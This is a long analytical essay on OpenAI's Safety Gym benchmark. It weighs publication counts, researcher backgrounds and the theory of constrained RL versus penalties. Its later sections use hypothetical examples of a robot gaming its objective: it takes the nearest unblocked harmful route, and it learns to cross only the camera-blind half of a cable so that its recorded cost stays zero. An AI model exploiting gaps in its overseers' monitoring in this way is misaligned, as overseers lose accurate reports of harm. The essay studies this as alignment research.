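This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many constrained RL papers describe their subject as "safe RL" or "constrained optimization", and the keyword list contained neither phrase. Researchers who work on constrained RL also cite a lot of ordinary RL, so their papers may sit in general RL clusters, a possibility Toner and Acharya mention for reward learning. A later CSET analysis found that papers using the words "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" were spread widely across AI clusters, while papers using words such as "interpretability" and "privacy" were concentrated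 in fewer clusters.

Still, the clusters make very rapid growth unlikely. Research on adversarial examples went from almost nothing before 2014 to a single cluster of 4,406 papers within several years. If safe exploration had grown on anything like that scale by 2021, when Toner and Acharya did their analysis, their search would probably have found some sign of it. The search could easily have missed a smaller increase, from dozens of papers a year to a few hundred.

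ETO covers more of the literature in less detail. It estimates that about 30,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, around 2% of all AI research. The count includes articles with an English title or abstract and excludes those published only in Chinese. ETO highlights clusters on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. Safe RL is not among them, but ETO presented these clusters as examples of prominent, fast-growing work, not as a full list. By Toner and Acharya's figures, safety is less than 1% of AI research, so estimates of the field's size differ by more than a factor of two depending on what one counts.

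### The three largest machine learning conferences

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. A language model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

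These figures also imply that the conferences accepted roughly 3,000 papers in 2019 and 12,000 in 2026. A topic that kept the same share would have produced four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, so a raw increase in constrained RL papers would prove little.

The subjects of the safety papers give no evidence that Safety Gym contributed to the rise in safety's share, although the rise starts in the year of its release. The classification divides these papers into 17 subdomains, none of which is for safe exploration or constrained RL. The largest are interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457, followed by adversarial robustness, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and safeguards.

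The counts also don't show that constrained RL had vanished from these conferences. The 17 subdomains add up to exactly 2,328, so every safety paper is in one of them. A constrained RL paper could be under alignment training or adversarial robustness, or outside the safety class. That class is defined around frontier AI and misalignment, and the other classes include reliability and general capabilities. A language model that read an abstract about a simulated robot and a cost limit could reasonably have chosen either of those two. The total of only nine safety papers in 2019 also suggests a narrow definition. Only a search through the labels of individual papers, which are public, could show how constrained RL papers were classified.

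### Stronger evidence of influence on methods

The case that Safety Gym influenced how researchers work is much stronger than the case that it made research grow. Later teams could have taken the CMDP from Altman's book or from CPO, but Safety Gym's cost limit of 25 is arbitrary, so the teams behind Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX and SafeOR-Gym are very unlikely to have all chosen it independently.

The baselines spread in a similar way. Ray and colleagues offered their results as a starting point for future work, and researchers used them as one. Developers still compare new algorithms with PPO-Lagrangian, and the Sauté team used TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The benchmark also damaged CPO's reputation. Achiam's own move to Lagrangian methods is direct evidence of the benchmark's influence, though only on one of the people who created it.

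The vocabulary also changed. In 2015, García and Fernández treated constraints as one of several ways to make RL safe. *GUARD*, a 2024 benchmark paper, uses "safe RL" and "constrained RL" interchangeably, which is close to what Ray and colleagues had proposed. It describes the field as having "emerged rapidly in the literature", but also says that existing algorithms remain difficult to compare, the problem Safety Gym was supposed to solve.

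None of this shows that the field grew. Researchers who would have built their own tasks may have used OpenAI's instead, which would make Safety Gym prominent without adding any papers. The change in vocabulary could also make the field appear to grow. If someone who used to work on risk-sensitive RL adds a cost limit and starts calling the work constrained RL, the number of constrained RL papers rises, but the total for safe RL stays the same.

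Safety Gym probably also led to some papers that would not otherwise have existed, because it reduced the work needed to publish a constrained RL algorithm. Before it, researchers had to design tasks, choose a measure of safety and get older algorithms to run on the new tasks. Afterwards, they could download all of this and spend their time on the algorithm. Researchers usually publish more when each paper takes less work, and constrained RL is unlikely to be a complete exception. Many of the additional papers were likely small improvements to existing algorithms. The available counts are too crude to show whether these papers made up a large or negligible part of the field's growth.

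### A comparison that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would compare constrained RL's share of all RL papers before and after 2019 with the same figures for related research that the benchmark did not serve. One candidate is provably safe RL, which seeks hard guarantees that an agent never takes an unsafe action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from most safe RL, which offers no such guarantee. Safety Gym's scoring suits provably safe RL poorly because it allows some harm on average.

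The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the comparison would work.

| Type of paper | Papers a year before 2019 | Papers a year afterwards | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All RL | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 times |
| Provably safe RL | 10 | 60 | 6 times |
| Constrained RL | 10 | 80 | 8 times |

In this example, constrained RL grows eightfold while RL as a whole grows fourfold, so constrained RL's share only doubles, from 1% to 2%. Provably safe RL also gains share, which suggests that interest in safety was rising generally. If constrained RL had grown at the same rate as provably safe RL, it would have had 60 papers a year. The benchmark would then account for at most about 20 of the 70 additional papers a year.

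Real data would be harder to interpret. Some researchers in provably safe RL may have used Safety Gym too, which would raise the comparison figure and hide part of the benchmark's effect. Others may have switched to constrained RL because of the benchmark, which would exaggerate the effect. CPO also gave constrained RL a boost that provably safe RL did not get, so one would have to check whether the two kinds of research were growing at similar rates in the years just before 2019. If constrained RL was already growing faster in 2018, Safety Gym can't be the whole explanation.

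A language model could label papers by what they do, which would avoid the problem of changing vocabulary. The 2026 conference classification shows that this is practical for tens of thousands of abstracts. That dataset starts in 2019, so it covers almost no time before the benchmark, and someone would need to add several earlier years.

It would also help to record which tasks each constrained RL paper used. If the number of papers with home-made tasks fell after 2019 by about as much as the number with Safety Gym tasks rose, the benchmark would mostly have replaced other tests. If papers with home-made tasks continued on their earlier trend and the Safety Gym papers were additional, the case for real growth would be much stronger.

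## Did it bring in new researchers or serve those already in the field?

Publication counts can't show who wrote the additional papers. People who already worked on constrained RL may have published more, or new people may have joined them. One way to tell the difference is to look at what researchers had published before OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. That gives three groups:

- **Established:** people who had published on safe control or safe RL.
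- **Switchers:** people who had published only in other areas of machine learning.
- **Beginners:** people who had not yet published.

Researchers who switched to safe RL or began their careers in it were new to the field, but Safety Gym didn't necessarily bring them in. A student might have chosen the subject because of CPO, a supervisor's interests or the hope of a job in robotics. To count as a recruit, a newcomer must have started on safe RL after the release, used Safety Gym early on, and probably would have worked on something else without it. Publication records show when people started and which tasks they used, but rarely why they chose the subject.

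### Eight researchers

A small sample shows how this test works. It consists of five lead authors whose methods appear in the CRAX comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, and the leaders of three groups that built later suites. It leaves out the two other safe RL methods in CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian and PPOCost, because both came from teams that were building benchmarks.

| Researcher | Work that put them in the sample | Group | Evidence |
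|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Stooke | PPO-PID | Not placed | Helped to test Safety Gym before its release |
| Yiming Zhang | FOCOPS | Not placed | The method dates from 2020 |
| Tengyu Xu | CRPO | Not placed | The method dates from 2021 |
| Aivar Sootla | Sauté RL | Not placed | The method dates from 2022 |
| Linrui Zhang | P3O | Not placed | The method dates from 2022 |
| Angela Schoellig, Toronto | safe-control-gym | Established | Co-wrote a 2017 paper on safe RL with stability guarantees |
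| Yaodong Yang, Beijing | Safety-Gymnasium | Not placed | The suite dates from 2023 |
| Thiago Simão, Eindhoven | CRAX | Not placed | The suite dates from 2026 |

Only Schoellig was clearly already in the field. The dates of the other works don't show what their authors had published earlier, so the sample could contain anywhere from zero to seven newcomers, which is too wide a range to favour any answer.

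Even if all eight people could be classified as newcomers or established researchers, the sample would be a poor guide, because it is tiny and includes only people whose methods or suites became well known. It leaves out anyone who tried Safety Gym as a student, published one paper and then changed subjects, and such people may well be the most typical recruits. The group leaders are also unlikely to be beginners, because people who run a research group have usually been publishing for years.

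The share of newcomers also has to be compared with what is normal. Students write many machine learning papers, so most topics probably have plenty of first authors who are new to them. Suppose 60% of first authors on Safety Gym papers had never published on safety. That would not be unusual if 60% of first authors in multi-agent RL were also new to their topic. A proper test would check the first author of every paper with a Safety Gym experiment and compare the share of newcomers with the share in a similar branch of RL.

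The main result for Zhang's method, FOCOPS, came from locomotion tasks and didn't depend on Safety Gym, while Sootla's team ran some of its tests in Safety Gym. Even if both lead authors turned out to be new to safe RL, there would be little reason to think the benchmark drew Zhang into the field, and only slightly more to think it drew Sootla.

Stooke's work depended on Safety Gym the most, since he ran the PID experiments on its tasks, but he was not an outsider. OpenAI thanked him in the 2019 announcement for discussions, research and testing, and the PID paper lists both him and Achiam at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. The paper therefore can't count as independent uptake of the benchmark. If Stooke had not worked on safety before, the project did bring him into the field, but through a team he worked with and before the software was public.

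### Achiam's route into safe RL

Joshua Achiam belongs in the established group, since he published CPO more than two years before Safety Gym. He first worked on exploration. In 2016 he and Shankar Sastry presented a method for tasks with rare rewards, which gives the agent an extra reward for reaching states that its own model of the environment failed to predict. In 2017 he published CPO and also presented work on agents that learn distinct skills without any reward.

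In his thesis, Achiam treats exploring to find rewards faster and exploring with less harm as related problems. In both cases he changes what the agent optimises so that it explores differently. His interest in safe exploration therefore grew out of ordinary RL research, without a shared benchmark to prompt it. Others could presumably have taken the same route.

Safety Gym and its first important follow-up, the PID paper, came from a small group of researchers who had already worked together. Dario Amodei and Pieter Abbeel both co-wrote Achiam's 2017 paper on learning skills. Amodei later co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, and Abbeel the PID paper.

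In 2018, a year before Safety Gym, Achiam created *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a web resource meant to help newcomers learn the field quickly. It includes a short introduction to the theory, an essay on how to grow into a research role, a reading list and simple implementations of six algorithms. Two of these, PPO and TRPO, later became baselines for Safety Gym.

A student who had worked through *Spinning Up* would have needed little extra preparation to start on constrained RL. OpenAI also released the code for its Safety Gym experiments, so running the baselines and then trying to improve on them was a plausible first research project. But this student had already decided to learn deep RL, and *Spinning Up* would deserve more of the credit for that than Safety Gym.

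### The Toronto group

Schoellig's Dynamic Systems Lab, at the University of Toronto's Institute for Aerospace Studies, built safe-control-gym. She belongs to the established group because she co-wrote, with Berkenkamp and colleagues, the 2017 paper *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. That work on Lyapunov functions connected control theory and RL two years before Safety Gym.

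Yuan and colleagues built safe-control-gym to bring control and RL researchers closer together. They had reviewed about five years of work on safe robot control and found that the two communities used different terms and made different assumptions about how much an engineer knows in advance. They also found few open-source simulations or implementations of control methods, so a control engineer and an RL researcher who both claimed to have a safe drone controller could not easily compare results.

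They addressed this by combining software that each community already knew. For RL researchers, they kept the commands of Gym, OpenAI's general interface for RL. For control engineers, they added CasADi, a tool that represents equations of motion and constraints as formulas. The suite came with classic controllers such as the linear quadratic regulator, which computes the best control action for a system with linear equations and a quadratic cost.

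Safety Gym had a minor part in this. Yuan and colleagues list it with two other safety suites in a feature comparison, where it lacks the symbolic equations and can constrain only the robot's state. Safe-control-gym can also constrain the control input, such as the force on a cart. OpenAI's ordinary Gym interface, which has no safety features, seems to have influenced safe-control-gym's design more than Safety Gym did.

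The safe-control-gym suite gave students in a control group a reason to work on RL. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, uses it to test how well model-free RL methods satisfy constraints, cope with disturbances and transfer to new conditions. These researchers did move between fields, but they were already interested in safe robots, and it was their own benchmark that helped them move.

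### The Beijing group

Ten people, mainly at Peking University's Institute for AI, built Safety-Gymnasium, with Yaodong Yang as senior author. They are more likely than the Toronto group to have been drawn into the field by Safety Gym, because they adopted its tasks and its way of measuring safety. Ji and colleagues write that Safety Gym "inspired this work" and that its contribution to the safe RL community can't be ignored.

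That is a first-hand statement of influence, but it is about a piece of software. To show recruitment, one of the ten would have to say they took up safe RL because of Safety Gym. They could equally have been working on safe RL already and decided to replace the old software because it frustrated them. Their paper discusses that frustration at length.

Ji and colleagues added multi-agent and robotic-hand tasks to their suite, building the hand tasks on DexterousHands, an existing set of environments. The team probably knew multi-agent RL and robot manipulation well, so some members may have moved into constrained RL from those areas. This is only a guess based on the tasks, and they may also have worked on safety before.

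At least two members of the group, Weidong Huang and Jiaming Ji, continued in safe RL and are listed first and second on the SafeDreamer paper. By then the group was producing both benchmarks and algorithms, as OpenAI's team did in 2019 and 2020.

The group also works on aligning language models. Several of its members helped develop Safe RLHF, which applies a cost limit to a language model's training. The two lines of work overlapped in time. Ji and colleagues created the code repository for Safety-Gymnasium in January 2023, and the paper they published that October already cited studies that used safe RL to make language models less toxic.

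The repository now belongs to an account called PKU-Alignment. The name shows that the group regards its robot benchmark and its language-model research as parts of one programme, though the account may have had a different name in 2023. If some members first came to safety through Safety Gym, then Safety Gym indirectly helped bring people into alignment research. The overlap in dates doesn't establish that, since an interest in alignment could instead have led them to safe RL.

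### AI safety researchers

Safety Gym came from people who worried about advanced AI, but the evidence from the months after its release is mixed on whether others with the same worries took it up. On 4 December 2019, 13 days after Safety Gym came out, the non-profit Partnership on AI released a different benchmark, SafeLife. *Introducing SafeLife* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes an environment for testing whether an agent avoids side effects, meaning changes to its surroundings that its task does not require.

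In Safety Gym, the designer decides in advance what counts as unsafe. SafeLife poses a different problem, which is to train an agent that does what people want and leaves everything else alone. The agent can greatly alter its surroundings, and an unsafe one tends to cause damage it can't undo.

Wainwright and Eckersley could hardly have built SafeLife in 13 days, so it was not a response to Safety Gym. Two organisations had evidently decided at about the same time that RL needed safety benchmarks, which is slight evidence against the idea that Safety Gym created the interest. SafeLife also gave AI safety researchers who wanted an RL benchmark in 2020 an alternative that was arguably closer to worries about powerful agents.

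Alignment researchers were also discussing exploration. The *January 2020 Newsletter* (2020) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, pointed readers to *Safe Exploration and Corrigibility*, a post by its researcher Evan Hubinger. (Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) The newsletter said the post was about a change in how deep RL researchers think about exploration, one that mattered for alignment. This is evidence that alignment researchers were interested in the subject, but not that they ran experiments on Safety Gym.

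In 2021, Achiam thought AI safety research and safety engineering were still far apart. In nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineering, teams identify hazards, write down safety requirements and check them throughout the life of a system. In his experience, most AI safety researchers hardly knew these methods. Some had decided that the older approaches to specification were unlikely to apply because AI behaviour is so hard to specify. He thought few people held this view outright but that weaker versions were common.

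Achiam had promoted constrained RL partly to close this gap, because a cost limit is a kind of explicit safety requirement. His complaint suggests that many AI safety researchers still weren't thinking in those terms a year and a half after the release. He was an advocate for the approach and gave no figures, so this is one informed person's impression. But if Safety Gym had become popular among them, he probably would have noticed and mentioned it.

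### What happened to OpenAI's own team?

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of Safety Gym ended by inviting people excited about safe exploration to apply for jobs. This was the most direct attempt at recruitment connected with the benchmark, and there is little sign that it worked. In his thesis, Achiam thanks four colleagues for their work on OpenAI's Safe Exploration team: Alex Ray, Christy Dennison, Ethan Knight and Stooke. All four had already contributed to Safety Gym when it came out, so the hiring call can't have recruited any of them.

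The list may not be complete. Achiam also thanks Yuhao Wan and Tyna Eloundou, whom he worked with in the OpenAI Scholars programme, but doesn't mention what they worked on. But a large and growing team would probably have left more evidence, and the thesis describes only one further project that followed Safety Gym, the PID method.

The people involved soon turned to other things. Amodei co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and later left to co-found the AI company Anthropic. Achiam's thesis also shows the change of subject. He credits GPT-3 as co-author of its final paragraph, and in the closing pages he argues that even the best constrained RL algorithm couldn't make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone had first assembled correct medical data and ways to evaluate the answers.

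He wanted "safety infrastructure" instead of more algorithms, such as standard procedures for analysing hazards, and datasets and tests for AI models in particular fields. He still considered Safety Gym useful for checking whether a learning method was well designed. But he wrote that it could not show whether a system was safe to use in the real world, because its hazards were crude versions of those in robotics and did not represent the dangers in other fields.

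Achiam stayed at OpenAI for several more years, in roles further and further from constrained RL. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, he became head of the mission alignment team in September 2024. Its job was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI later moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. He had left by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which reported several departures from the company's safety and alignment teams.

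Nothing in this history shows that Safety Gym failed as a research tool. Language models became much more important to OpenAI, which would by itself explain the change of direction. But the company did not build the lasting research programme on safe exploration that it seemed to promise in its hiring call, and people elsewhere had to maintain the tasks. Anyone who joined the field after about 2021 was more likely to learn about the subject from a group like the one in Beijing than from the benchmark's creators.

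### Recruits, regulars and students

If Safety Gym mainly brought in new researchers, there should be people with no earlier interest in safety who started with its tasks and cite it as their reason for entering the field. The cases above don't include a clear example. The Beijing group could be one, depending on what its members worked on first. Stooke might be another, though he would have come in through OpenAI's project rather than the public release.

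There is better evidence that Safety Gym served existing researchers. Achiam and Schoellig had both published on safe RL by 2017. Researchers who built later suites also describe benchmarks as useful mainly for comparing algorithms, which most helps people who already have one. Tomilin and colleagues credit Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium with establishing common tasks that make this comparison easier, and Yuan and colleagues wanted the same for control and RL.

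However, this evidence comes mostly from well-known people, who were the most likely to be in the field already. On the third reading, the students who wrote the less famous papers had chosen RL anyway and found Safety Gym a convenient first project. This seems likely to describe more people than outright recruitment does. A student who knew PPO could begin without a robot or any training in control theory, and Safety-Gymnasium's simpler installation later made it easier still.

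How much the benchmark achieved by attracting such students depends on what they would have done otherwise. Safe RL gained a researcher if a student worked on cost limits instead of training agents to play video games, even though the total number of RL researchers stayed the same. But Safety Gym only saved some time for a student who would have studied safe RL anyway with home-made tasks. Both students could have published a first paper in 2021 with Safety Gym in the experiments, so anyone trying to tell them apart would have to ask what they had planned to work on.

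## Does constraining an agent help to align it, in principle?

In constrained RL, a designer writes a reward function and a cost function, and either can be wrong. If the designer leaves a harm out of both, the agent has no reason to avoid it. Ray and colleagues raised this objection themselves in the Safety Gym paper, writing that critics think constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

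At the time, many alignment researchers were trying to avoid hand-written safety rules because they expected such rules to miss some harms and accidentally encourage others. They wanted agents to use human data, such as people's choices between two behaviours, to infer what people want.

### The forgotten power cable

Suppose a robot carries parts across a workshop and earns a reward of 1 for each delivery. Its designer doesn't want it to hurt anyone or break anything, so it incurs a cost of 1 whenever it touches a person or a vase. A power cable also runs across the floor, but the designer forgets to include it in the cost. The robot can take one of three routes.

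| Route | Deliveries per hour | People or vases touched | Cable crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the workbenches | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Over the cable | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Around the outside | 8 | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained on the reward alone goes past the workbenches and never touches the cable. An agent trained with a cost limit of zero takes the next fastest route instead and drives over the cable ten times an hour. The limit can't be any stricter, so only a better cost function would protect the cable.

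In this example the constraint makes things worse for the cable. Alignment researchers call this kind of failure a "nearest unblocked strategy" because the agent can't use one harmful plan, so it takes the closest plan that the rules allow. But a single reward with a penalty has the same flaw, since any penalty per contact worth more than two-thirds of a delivery would also send the robot over the cable.

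How much the objection matters depends on whether people can list the harms in advance. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has compared advanced AI with traffic lights. Mistakes are serious in both cases, but engineers can probably write down formal safety conditions for traffic lights, while no one can formally specify what people want from an advanced AI system. A workshop robot is somewhere in between, because its designer might leave the cable off the list at first but would probably add it after the first accident.

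### Learning what to forbid

Ray and colleagues replied that designers don't have to write the cost function by hand. Methods that learn a reward from human data can learn a cost in much the same way.

For example, a demonstration can reveal a prohibition when a person passes up an easier way to do the task. Suppose people used to carry the parts across the workshop. The designer estimates that someone with no objection to crossing the cable would step over it 80% of the time and walk around it 20% of the time. Five workers in a row walk around it. If there were no rule about the cable, the probability of this would be 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If there were a rule and everyone obeyed it, the probability would be 1. A learning program that initially gave such a rule a 1% chance should now give it a probability of

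0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032) ≈ 0.97

The calculation only works if the designer knows what the workers were trying to do, because a detour is evidence of a rule only if they would otherwise have taken the direct path. It also doesn't identify the reason for the detour, which might have been a wet patch next to the cable. And the workers' behaviour provides no information about harmful things only a robot could do, such as crossing the room at 40 kilometres an hour.

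People can fill some of these gaps by judging behaviour that hasn't happened yet. Jan Leike and colleagues used human feedback on hypothetical behaviour to teach agents to avoid traps. This helps with safe exploration because an agent doesn't have to fall into a trap to learn about it.

Later researchers also used tasks like those in Safety Gym to try to learn constraints. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* learns the constraints together with the policy. The research-data catalogue of TIB, a German science library, lists the paper's test cases as two navigation tasks, Circle and Goal, and a speed-limited running task. On such tasks, researchers can check the learned constraints against the simulator's true cost, as Ray and colleagues had suggested. But it is far easier to learn that a circle on the floor is dangerous than to learn what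 people consider harmful.

### Do prohibitions transfer better than goals?

Ray and colleagues also conjectured that keeping reward and cost separate might make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and might make agents meet those requirements more robustly.

They argued that learning algorithms usually need less data when they exploit the structure of a problem, because they have fewer possible solutions to search. A division into things to do and things not to do is one such structure. To illustrate transfer, they described a robot that assembles widgets. Its reward function may be useless for assembling another product, but a cost function that penalizes striking a human remains relevant whatever the robot builds.

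That seems right for a rule against hitting people, but other prohibitions depend on the task. A rule against cutting human skin is sensible for a factory robot but would make a surgical robot useless. In Safety Gym's Button task, pressing the same button can be the goal at one moment and a violation the next, so the cost function has to depend on the current goal.

Much of the benefit would also be available without a limit. A designer who uses penalties can keep the function that measures harm, replace the one that measures task success, and add the two together again. A limit helps with combining the two because, as with the delivery robot, it can stay the same when the rewards change.

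Ray and colleagues presented these ideas as conjectures and did not test them. A direct test would train two agents on the same human judgements, with one learning a single score and the other learning a separate reward and cost. Researchers would then change the goal, keep the dangers the same, and compare the true cost of each agent's behaviour. Work on learning constraints within one task doesn't make this comparison, and neither did the training experiments in CRAX, which never moved agents between different tasks. The conjectures are plausible, but the experiments described here provide little evidence for or against them.

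### When a limit equals a penalty

A mathematical result gives a clearer answer to the related question of whether a constrained agent pursues a different kind of objective from an ordinary one. The result is about the Lagrangian score from earlier, R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ is the penalty per unit of cost.

1. For any penalty λ of zero or more, let D(λ) be the highest score that any policy can reach.
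2. A policy within the limit has C(π) ≤ d, so its score is at least as high as its reward. D(λ) is therefore never lower than P*, the highest reward possible within the limit.
3. Choose the penalty that makes D(λ) as low as possible, and call the result D*. The difference D* − P* is the duality gap.

If the duality gap is zero, the constrained problem has the same optimal value as an ordinary RL problem with the right penalty. Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero for a general class of policies, under the standard condition that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. For the earlier delivery robot, with its penalty of 4/30, D* and P* are both 8.

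The result is somewhat surprising, because a zero gap is normally a property of convex problems, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that constrained RL is not convex in the policy. To see why the gap is still zero, suppose an agent flips a weighted coin before each episode to choose between two policies. Its expected reward and cost are weighted averages of theirs, so on a graph of reward against cost, it can reach any point on the straight line between them. The upper edge of the reachable points therefore has no dents, so some straight line touches it at the best policy within the limit, and the slope of that line is the right penalty.

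Paternain and colleagues conclude that constraints and fixed penalties trace the same Pareto front, the set of policies whose reward can't be raised without also raising the cost. A constrained agent is therefore still a maximiser. Setting a limit, like setting a penalty, picks a point on the front, and the same reward and cost functions determine where the front is. If those functions leave out the power cable, no choice of limit will make the agent take it into account.

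Ray and colleagues argue for constraints on the grounds that cost functions can express a vast range of prohibitions. They base this on the reward hypothesis, the idea that reward functions can describe everything people mean by goals. But if the hypothesis is true, a single reward function should in principle be able to express both the goals and the prohibitions.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

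The theorem has several limitations, some of which favour constraints. Equal values don't guarantee equal behaviour. Even at the right penalty, the delivery robot had no reason to choose the mixture that met the limit. Paternain and colleagues also caution that their result doesn't mean an algorithm can always solve the problem. For neural networks and other restricted sets of policies, they show only that the gap is approximately zero if the set is rich enough.

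A larger exception arises when the designer doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves. A cautious designer might want to keep the cost within the limit, and make the reward as high as possible, even under the worst plausible conditions for each. Those conditions may differ. For example, a slippery floor might cause the most collisions while a crowded floor causes the most delays. Reward and cost then come from two different imagined environments, and the argument about straight lines no longer works.

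*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which an unknown probability lies between a lower and an upper value. The duality gap is zero if the two values are the same, but the paper shows that it can be positive if they differ, in which case no penalty gives the constrained problem's optimal value. Most real environments are uncertain in this way, so a limit can sometimes express a requirement that a single penalty can't.

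The equivalence also depends on the kind of limit. It holds for a limit on average cost because cost and reward then combine into a single score. They don't combine this way when the limit must hold in every episode, which is why the theory behind Sauté RL needed an infinite penalty.

Finally, the theorem describes only the best policy, not the policies the agent tries during training. Ray and colleagues objected to fixed penalties partly because even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't require safety during training. The objection is fair, but the usual constrained algorithms don't guarantee safety during training either. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists no theoretical guarantee of safety, during training or after it, for PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian or CPO. According to the survey, methods that do aim to guarantee safety during training typically use a limit on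 every step.

### What a limit adds

The main practical advantage of constraints is that a designer can set a limit without first finding the right penalty, as the delivery robot example showed. OpenAI described this as choosing outcomes instead of trade-offs.

An outsider can also check whether an agent meets a limit. Suppose an inspector measures a robot's cost in 100 episodes and finds an average of 22 with a standard deviation of 20. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 26, so the robot may or may not meet a limit of 25. After 400 episodes with the same average and spread, the interval is about 20 to 24, which is good evidence that the robot meets the limit. An inspector who knew only that training had used a penalty of 0.2 per unit of cost could infer very little about how often the robot causes harm.

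Such a check covers only the harms in the cost function, so the workshop robot would get a perfect score even while wearing through the cable.

A limit may also be a more natural way to express what people want. A researcher who summarised Safety Gym for other alignment researchers soon after its release wasn't sure that constraints would help with alignment, for the reason Ray and colleagues had discussed. The researcher was still somewhat optimistic, because people often seem to think in terms of constraints and vague goals rather than exact trade-offs. Most drivers, for example, could say they want to get home quickly without hitting anyone, but not how many minutes a collision is worth.

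Aray, a forum commenter who had worked on Safety Gym and is presumably Alex Ray, expected a smooth range between things people want and things they don't. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but people would also like it to avoid movements that wear it out faster than necessary. Such a range is hard to reconcile with the paper's division into things to do and things not to do. A designer could limit total wear, but there may be no natural place to set the limit, and a penalty per unit of wear might work just as well.

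### Hubinger and Shah on safe exploration

Aray's comment was part of a discussion started by *Safe Exploration and Corrigibility*, the post by Evan Hubinger that MIRI's newsletter recommended in January 2020. Hubinger was considering agents that have learned a goal of their own, which may differ from the one their designers intended. Suppose the designers want an agent to reach the end of a maze, but it has learned to look for a green arrow instead. In a larger maze where the arrow isn't at the end, the agent will explore to find the arrow, not to discover whether the arrow was the right goal.

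Shah replied that Hubinger was mixing up two kinds of exploration. Across episodes, a training algorithm written by people makes the agent try different things to find out what earns reward. Within an episode, the agent itself may gather information about its surroundings. Safety Gym adds up cost over all of training, so Shah thought it was clearly about the first kind. He also saw the constraints as part of the objective that people specify for training, and thought they were useful because the right penalty is hard to find.

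Hubinger wrote a second post, *Exploring Safe Exploration*, to set out his view more clearly. It took issue with the idea that safe exploration means avoiding accidental mistakes, because the meaning of "accidental" depends on whose point of view one takes:

- **The engineer's:** any failure that the engineer didn't intend is an accident, which covers most of AI safety.
- **The agent's:** an accident is a failure that the agent didn't intend. Avoiding those makes the agent more capable, but not necessarily safer for anyone else.
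- **The training objective's:** an accident is anything that scores badly, which includes every failure to cope with a new situation.

He preferred to define safe exploration as better exploration across episodes, so that the agent's experiments during training lose less of the reward it is supposed to earn.

Shah answered that he had been reporting how machine learning researchers use the term, and he didn't want alignment researchers to give it a second meaning. He agreed that the definition makes little sense for powerful AI systems, because it takes the viewpoint of an engineer outside the whole system, but he thought it made a lot of sense for current ones. The engineers of a self-driving car want to train it without any collisions, and they can use their knowledge to guide training, for example by having a person block dangerous actions.

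That approach works only while the engineer can recognise danger before the agent acts. An engineer can probably do this for a car approaching a wall, but may not be able to for a system that makes plans its engineers don't understand.

Hubinger then said that he would count constraints as part of the training objective, "only specified slightly differently". He therefore saw constrained optimisation more as a way of designing rewards than as a safe exploration technique, though it also has a safe exploration component when it limits what the agent tries during training. He and Shah agreed on this point, and the duality result supports them. They disagreed mostly about what to call safe exploration.

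Shah's more serious doubt, which he raised in his comments on the Safety Gym paper, was that an agent has to violate the constraints to learn what they are. This approach can therefore never achieve zero violations without another source of information, such as a human overseer. He was unsure how much this mattered in the long term. He worried mainly about AI systems that plot against people because their goals differ, and less about systems that don't yet know what people want them to avoid.

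Some alignment researchers have since used "safe exploration" much more broadly. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a forum post, counts it as a failure of safe exploration if an otherwise corrigible AI system steers an asteroid into the Earth, starts a nuclear war or removes the oxygen from the atmosphere. This definition covers a large part of alignment, but it doesn't make Safety Gym's methods any more relevant to alignment. Agents trained with those methods learn what to avoid by making mistakes, and an agent can't learn to avoid nuclear war that way.

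### Harms that the overseer can't see

A correct cost function is not enough if no one can measure the cost. Safety Gym's simulator can always compute whether the robot is inside a hazard, but in a real workshop, a sensor or a person has to detect the harm.

Suppose the designer adds the cable to the cost function and installs a camera to detect crossings, but the camera covers only half of the cable. The robot will learn to cross the uncovered half. Its recorded cost is zero, so it meets the limit, but it still damages the cable ten times an hour. This happens because training favours the fastest route with no recorded cost, and it doesn't require the robot to have any notion of deceiving people.

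Random errors are much easier to correct. If the camera covered the whole cable but missed half of the crossings at random, the recorded cost would be about half the true cost, and the designer could halve the limit to compensate. No such correction works if the robot can affect which crossings the camera misses.

Learning the cost function from people doesn't solve this problem, because people can only judge what they see. If they rate videos from the same camera, the learned cost function will have the same blind spot. Better sensors and occasional inspections of the cable itself would help.

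### Good behaviour that ends with training

An agent trained with the right cost function and perfect sensors can still cause harm later. Training changes the policy according to how the agent behaves at the time, and more than one policy can behave well during training.

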